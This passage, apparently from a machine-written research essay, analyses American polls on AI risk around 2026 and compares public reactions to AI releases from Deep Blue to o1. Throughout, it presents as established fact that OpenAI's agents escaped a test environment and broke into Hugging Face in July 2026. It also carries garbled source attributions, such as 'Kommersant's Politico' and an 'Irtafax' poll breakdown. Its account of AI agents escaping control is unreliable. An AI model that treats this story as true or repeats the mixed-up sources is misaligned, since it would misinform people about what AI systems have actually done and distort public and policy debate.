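The breach was sudden, without any well-known precedent, and harmful to a particular company. Its damage was small compared with an oil spill, but many experts took it as a sign of worse to come, and such signals matter in theories of how risks get amplified. It fits the condition about timing less well, because few people could have understood the whole story on any single day. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, and the detailed reports didn't come out until late August.

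The warnings came mostly in September. A researcher at Anthropic resigned publicly because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another scientist at the company, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of uncontrolled AI models might be able to take over the internet.

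Organised groups were ready this time. On 15 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a meeting in Washington. Experts, people from the industry and lawmakers there called for much stronger action, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that Sanders had also proposed a bill to ban the development of AI far more intelligent than people.

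The problem was widely discussed and campaigners had several proposals, but Trump was unwilling to sign one into law. He dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" and wanted fast development. At the end of September he met technology executives at the White House, where, he said, they signed a "constitution" to police themselves. The House of Representatives was also in recess until November.

### Striking answers to new questions

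Pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in the weeks that followed, and many of the results were startling. Most came from questions that pollsters had not asked before, so there were no earlier results to compare them with.

Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September, in the days after Amodei's essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is a typical headline from the coverage. The majority was 63%, and it depends on where one draws the line. The Russian news agency Interfax gives the full set of answers:

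| Risk that AI will one day destroy humanity | Share |
|---|---|
| It almost certainly will | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% |
| Moderate risk | 26% |
| Very low risk | 15% |
| No risk | 7% |
| Don't know | 15% |

Only 37% saw a significant risk or worse. Someone who chose "moderate" may have considered extinction a serious possibility or picked the middle option because it felt safe. Public First put the same question to over 2,000 people in each of five other countries. According to the Ukrainian site Irtafax, between 55% and 65% in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk, so the American result wasn't unusual.

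YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16–18 September. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share were worried that people would use AI to do harm. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the highest figure. Among 1,202 adults surveyed on 24–27 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A YouGov poll that spring found 45% concerned about AI ending the human race.

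Quinnipiac's question set a much lower bar than YouGov's, however. Quinnipiac asked whether some future system "could potentially threaten" survival, which it could do without causing what YouGov asks about, "the end of the human race on Earth". In December 2025, seven months before the breach, YouGov asked Britons a question closer to Quinnipiac's, and 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Those respondents were British rather than American, but the result shows that a question like Quinnipiac's can produce a figure in the seventies without any recent disaster.

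Two more polls came out in October. In one from the AP-NORC Center, described by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. An Economist/YouGov poll in May, before September's warnings, had already found 71% saying AI was developing too fast. The pollsters differ, so the lower October figure doesn't show that concern fell, but it gives no sign that concern rose after the warnings.

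The other October poll, by Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, asked people to judge the risks of AI's growth. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, while 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs and 73% saw a high risk of it hacking secure computer systems.

Hacking came first, possibly because of the July breach by OpenAI's agents, but it is unclear whether the breach influenced people's fears. People have worried about hackers for decades, and nobody had asked this question before the breach, so there is no earlier result to compare. Quinnipiac's results are some evidence against a link. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. If the breach had made a deep impression, one might expect more people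 to fear the agents.

The Ipsos polls also show how much wording can matter. In the October poll, 57% called AI bad for society. In an Ipsos poll for Reuters a few weeks earlier, only 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society. Half of the respondents in the Reuters poll were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly everyone in October chose "good" or "bad". Most of the 18-point gap probably comes from how Ipsos asked the question, and that gap is larger than the whole rise Pew recorded in 2023.

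### What the repeated questions show

Only a few pollsters asked the same question both before and after the warnings.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity (liberals) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
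| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity (conservatives) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over the four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times, 39% was the highest share since the series began in March. But the three-point rise from August could easily be chance, because the poll's margin of error was three points and, if the August poll was about as precise, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points. The August poll was also taken after the breach, so this comparison mainly tests the effect of the September warnings.

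Obscurity can't explain why this figure moved so little, though it may explain why nobody worried about Cicero. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Quinnipiac's question covers the breach as well as the warnings, and the share expecting more harm than good fell by two points. Assuming both polls had a margin of error of about 3.5 points, the margin on the change is five, so the true change was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. That makes a jump like the one in 2023 very unlikely on this question. However, the question asks about daily life, and people could become much more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse.

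YouGov's question about extinction is the better test, and the rise among liberals is large. But *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares September with 2023, so the change covers three years. If liberals make up about three in ten adults and nobody else changed their minds, the national figure would have risen by about six points over that period.

Some of that rise may well have come before the breach. Pew had already found Democrats becoming more concerned about AI, and Republicans less so, between 2023 and 2025. A general response to alarming news should also have affected conservatives, who had heard about the same breach and resignation. Perhaps it did, but Trump's dismissal of the warnings cancelled out the effect.

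YouGov itself was less cautious about a different survey. Its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) presents an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* makes a similar claim about Britain in the week of the warnings. YouGov could be right about both countries. The share of people calling the risks serious could rise quickly while Quinnipiac's figure changed little, because Quinnipiac asks people to weigh harm against good.

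Gallup, Quinnipiac and YouGov had all found concern rising before July, and Semafor reported the Gallup results well before the September warnings. Neither the breach nor Amodei's essay can have caused these increases. Even if autumn polls were clearly higher than spring ones, part of the difference might be the earlier trend continuing rather than a response to either event.

The polls don't clearly show that the events of 2026 raised concern. A large rise in general worry by late September looks unlikely, but a rise in existential worry is quite possible, especially among liberals. It may also have been too early to tell, since Pew's poll just after ChatGPT came out was a poor guide to opinion the following summer.

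Public support for action is less in doubt. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Both results suggest that campaigners would have a lot of public support if a policy window opened, but neither shows that the breach created that support.

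It is also unclear whose warnings the public would find credible. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Amodei says his own industry should slow down, a sceptic may suspect he is advertising the power of his products. The researcher who gave up his job is harder to dismiss on those grounds, but far fewer people will have heard of him. No poll seems to have tested which of these warnings, if any, people believed.

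### Capability behind the incidents

Even if concern rose after the breach, that wouldn't show that capability has no effect on opinion, because greater capability made the breach possible. The chatbots of 2023 couldn't have escaped from a test environment and broken into another company. Amodei's warning was also about what AI models could now do and might soon be able to do. Capability may raise concern after a delay, once AI systems are capable enough to cause an incident or alarm the people who build them.

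The machines' limited abilities explain the lack of public concern about as well as the absence of incidents does. Deep Blue could only play chess, and Watson could only answer quiz clues, so neither could have caused an incident such as a break-in at a company. This makes it hard to tell whether people stayed calm because the machines were too limited or because they never went wrong. An unlimited machine that never went wrong would be a useful comparison, but none exists.

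There are still reasons to treat the incident as a separate cause of public concern. An escape also depends on human mistakes, as Anthropic's badly configured tests show. With better precautions, the same agents, with the same abilities, might have spent July trying and failing to break out of a closed environment, and almost nobody outside OpenAI would have heard about it. The fatal crash in Tempe also apparently made drivers more fearful of self-driving cars, although it was evidence of the car's limitations.

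The order of events in 2026 helps to roughly distinguish the two readings. AI systems could already do many hours of skilled work by spring, and the Pew poll that McClain and Park describe dates from the last week of June, before the breach. If a later Pew poll with the same wording finds much more concern, the breach and the warnings are more likely to be the cause than abilities the models already had in June. The comparison will be imperfect, because companies kept releasing better models that autumn and concern among young adults was already rising.

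## How the explanations fare when the cases are compared

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were both highly capable and out of control, so their case can't show whether capability or loss of control worries people more. ChatGPT combined even more possible causes of worry, but comparing it with the other advances may help to separate them.

### What a few cases can show

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described two ways to find a cause by comparing cases. The method of agreement looks for what several cases of an effect have in common. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, four students go to the nurse's office after eating different lunches that all included coleslaw, so the coleslaw is the likely cause. The method of difference compares a case where the effect happened with an otherwise identical case where it didn't. Mill's example is a man shot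 through the heart. He was healthy a moment earlier and only the wound is new, so the shot killed him.

*The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* (Kurzman, 2025) reports that Mill thought neither method would work for questions about society, and that many later social scientists overlooked this. Suppose a country that restricts trade is richer than two countries that don't. It may share one advantage with one of them and a different advantage with the other, and be richer because it has both. Similarly, ChatGPT shared open access with the image generators and fluent language with GPT-3. Concern may have risen because ChatGPT had both, even if neither was enough alone.

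A few cases can still refute a strong claim. One fluent system that left concern unchanged refutes the claim that fluent language is sufficient to raise concern, and one rise in concern without a warning refutes the claim that a warning is necessary. The political scientists Mahoney and Goertz note that researchers who study a few cases usually look for necessary or sufficient conditions, while statisticians estimate average effects.

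Ten cases are too few to estimate the average effect of each of the nine explanations. With a starting level, there would be ten quantities to estimate, leaving no cases to check the estimates against. A refuted claim may also be partly true. If fluent language added two points to public concern, the increase after Cicero would have been too small for any poll to detect, and language would wrongly look irrelevant.

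Even the counterexamples are weaker evidence than they seem. Lieberson's *Small N's and big conclusions* lists what reasoning from a few cases has to assume, including that a cause always has its effect, that measurements have no errors, and that causes don't interact. But polls do have errors, and a warning may well work better on people who have just tried an impressive program.

### The cases side by side

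These rules decide each entry, and a question mark shows that it is doubtful.

- A system was open if anyone could use it within three months of its announcement without the company's approval. It gets a question mark if they had to pay.
- It had fluent language if it could write connected sentences. Watson gave answers of only a few words.
- Its benefit was obvious if most people could see a use for it. A question mark means that the useful version was still to come, or that few people needed or could get it.
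- Fit with a danger story depends on whether the system acted on its own, did many kinds of things and could affect the people who heard about it. Meeting none of these conditions counts as "no", one as "no?", two as "yes?" and all three as "yes".
- Warnings count if well-known experts or executives spoke publicly, within six months, of serious danger from that system or others like it.
- A change in concern needs a trend question from both sides of the release, with the polls no more than about two years apart.

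| Advance | Open to public | Fluent language | Obvious benefit | Fits danger story | Prominent warnings | Change in concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | No | No | No | No | No? | Not measured |
| Watson | No | No? | Yes? | No | No | Not measured |
| AlphaGo | No | No | No | No | No? | Not measured |
| GPT-3 | No | Yes | Yes? | No? | No | None? |
| AlphaFold 2 | No | No | Yes | No | No | None? |
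| Image generators | Yes | No | Yes? | No? | No | None? |
| Cicero | No | Yes | No | No? | No | None? |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Rise? |
| GPT-4 | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Rise? |
| o1 | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | No? | None |

The danger story column is the least reliable, because anyone filling it in today already knows when concern rose. Some of the warnings are also borderline. Deep Blue alarmed a columnist and Kasparov, and AlphaGo worried some less famous researchers. The open letter of March 2023 came less than four months after ChatGPT, but it was mainly about systems beyond GPT-4.

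The last column contains less information than it seems to, because the seven advances with any measurement share only four pairs of polls. GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 both depend on Gallup's question about losing one's own job. The image generators and Cicero share Pew's polls of 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 share the same measured rise.

British data give some extra support to the entries for GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the share of Britons who see AI as a top threat to human survival rose suddenly in 2023, after six years of tracking during which both systems were released. But YouGov mentions both ChatGPT and the extinction statement as background to the rise, so the British data don't help separate the chatbot's effect from that of the warnings.

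Taken at face value, the table rules out a few simple explanations. Fluent language wasn't enough to raise concern, since GPT-3, Cicero and o1 all had it. Open access wasn't enough either, since the image generators and o1 had it. Obvious benefits don't always prevent concern, which rose even though ChatGPT was useful to millions of people. o1 is the most important counterexample because so many people had heard of chatbots by then, but it counts only if the public could still become more worried in 2024.

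The table can't show that any factor was unnecessary for public concern to rise. That would require a case where concern rose without the factor, and the one measured rise followed two systems with a "yes" or "yes?" in every column.

The choice of cases is another weakness. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are obvious cases to include because concern rose after them, but the MIT slides warn against choosing cases by their outcome. A complete list of major AI releases would probably include many more with no recorded rise in concern.

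### Four pairs

Seawright, in *Beyond Mill* (2018), spells out what a comparison of two cases has to assume. Let $Y$ be the change in concern after a release. The effect of opening ChatGPT to everyone is

$$Y_{\text{ChatGPT}}(\text{open}) - Y_{\text{ChatGPT}}(\text{closed})$$

Nobody observed how much a ChatGPT with a waiting list would have changed public concern, because ChatGPT never had one. Using GPT-3 as a substitute gives the right answer only if GPT-3 changed concern exactly as much as that version of ChatGPT would have.

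Comparing GPT-3 with ChatGPT gives only weak support to any single explanation. Both came from OpenAI and wrote fluent English, but they differed in capability, ease of use and timing, and ChatGPT came out shortly before the warnings about AI risk. Any of these differences could explain why Gallup found more worry about jobs in 2023 than in GPT-3's time. A closer comparison is GPT-3 before and after OpenAI dropped its waiting list. Concern hardly changed then, though few people outside software noticed that the list was gone.

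Cicero and ChatGPT came out eight days apart, so they had the same public, news and pollsters. Both were fluent, but they differed in access and generality (Cicero could only play Diplomacy), and far more people heard about ChatGPT. Polls can hardly separate the effects of releases this close together. Pew's December 2022 poll found little change after either one. It is reasonable to credit the later rise in concern to ChatGPT, mostly because people were talking about it and had forgotten Cicero.

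The image generators and ChatGPT opened to the public within a few months of each other, and their output differed mainly in being pictures or text. But ChatGPT was also useful in more jobs, far more people knew its name, and the warnings of 2023 were mostly about systems like it, so the comparison doesn't show that language is the best explanation for the rise in concern. The polls don't cleanly separate the effects of pictures and text either, because the best-known fake pictures spread during the rise that followed ChatGPT.

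GPT-4 and o1 are the best-measured pair. Pew asked the same question before and after each release, and concern rose by 14 points around GPT-4 and fell by one point around o1. Both models were general, fluent and offered by OpenAI to paying customers. By the time of o1, chatbots were no longer new and the warnings were less prominent. Concern was also already higher, and fewer people would have noticed o1's improvements.

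The September 2026 case helps a little to separate the effect of novelty from the effect of warnings, because the warnings were very prominent but chatbots were almost four years old. General worry did not clearly jump in the following weeks, which is some evidence that warnings alone aren't enough to raise public concern, although it may have been too early to tell.

The historical record is unlikely to contain a much better pair of cases to compare. But the explanations lead to different predictions on three points that new data could settle.

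### Does using AI frighten people or only inform them?

If using AI frightens people, concern should rise as more people use it. But people may instead learn what AI can do without becoming more worried, in which case any rise in concern must have another cause. The British experiment with ChatGPT supports this second explanation, though it covered only half an hour of use.

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 48% of American voters used AI at least monthly in December 2025, six points more than in June, and that more voters were worried than two years earlier. These national trends can't show whether the new users became worried or the people who avoided AI did.

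A panel, which interviews the same people before and after a release, would be much better. It is also more precise. The standard error of the average change is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much people's answers vary, $n$ is the number of people and $r$ is the correlation between their two answers. For two separate samples, $r$ is zero. In Annenberg's panel it was 0.64 for AI's impact on the country, which would make the error 40% smaller. Interviewing 1,000 people twice would then be about as informative as two separate polls of 2,800.

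*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows why a panel also needs a comparison group. Eighty-nine people at a Harvard event estimated existential risk from AI before and after it, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They had chosen to attend and were already unusually worried. Nobody who stayed away answered the same questions, so it is hard to separate the effect of the event from the effect of being asked twice.

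To test whether using a new model frightens people, researchers could offer free subscriptions to it by lottery. If it does, the winners should become more worried than the losers over the following months. If use only informs people, the winners should know more than the losers about what the model can do but be no more worried.

### Does capability matter without a warning?

People may see a more capable system and draw their own conclusions about its risks. Alternatively, a capability leap may only make warnings more believable, and so have little effect when nobody is giving any.

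A later rise in concern doesn't show which explanation is correct. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between Quinnipiac's April 2025 and March 2026 polls. Chatbots were open and fluent throughout that period, so those two properties alone can't explain the rise. But warnings also continued, including Amodei's in early 2026 of an "unusually painful" disruption to jobs, so the rise doesn't show that warnings are unnecessary.

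An experiment could test whether a new AI capability raises concern on its own or mainly by making warnings believable. Researchers would show some participants a demonstration of a striking new ability, others a warning from a well-known expert, others both, and the rest neither. If capability matters on its own, the demonstration should raise concern even without the warning. If it mainly makes warnings believable, showing both should raise concern by much more than the sum of their separate effects.

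An estimate of how much one effect depends on another has twice the standard error of an estimate of a single effect, so it needs four times the sample to be as precise. Researchers would need around 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of 0.16 standard deviations, which is about the average effect of describing the fictional assistant Corion as autonomous.

Frequent polls would add evidence from outside the laboratory. If Pew had asked its question every week in early 2023, it could have shown whether concern was already climbing before the open letter of 22 March. A weekly poll now could show whether concern climbs after future releases that come without prominent warnings.

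### Had concern reached a ceiling by 2023?

If nearly everyone who could be frightened by AI was already concerned before o1 came out, o1 and later models may have been capable of frightening people without raising concern any further. We could then learn little about reasoning models from the flat trend in Pew's polls.

A strict ceiling on concern already looks unlikely. Fox found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years. The increase exceeds the margin of error for the change, which is about 4.2 points if the earlier poll was as precise. Fox's question measures how worried people are, so it can detect an increase that Pew's question would miss.

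YouGov's figures on extinction are even harder to reconcile with a ceiling on concern. Liberals and conservatives started at almost the same level in 2023, but only liberals became more worried. A ceiling at that level would have prevented the increase among liberals too. Perhaps each group has its own ceiling, but testing that would require specifying each ceiling before the next poll.

Pew's next poll with the same wording could show whether concern, as its question measures it, has reached a ceiling. A figure of 55% or more would be too far above 52% to attribute to chance, and would show that concern still had room to rise. Another 52% would be ambiguous, because people might be unable to become more concerned or might not have been moved by the events of 2026. A panel survey could distinguish these by asking people to rate their worry from 0 to 10. A ceiling would be a good explanation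 if most of those who didn't react were already at 9 or 10, but not if they were at 5 and stayed there.
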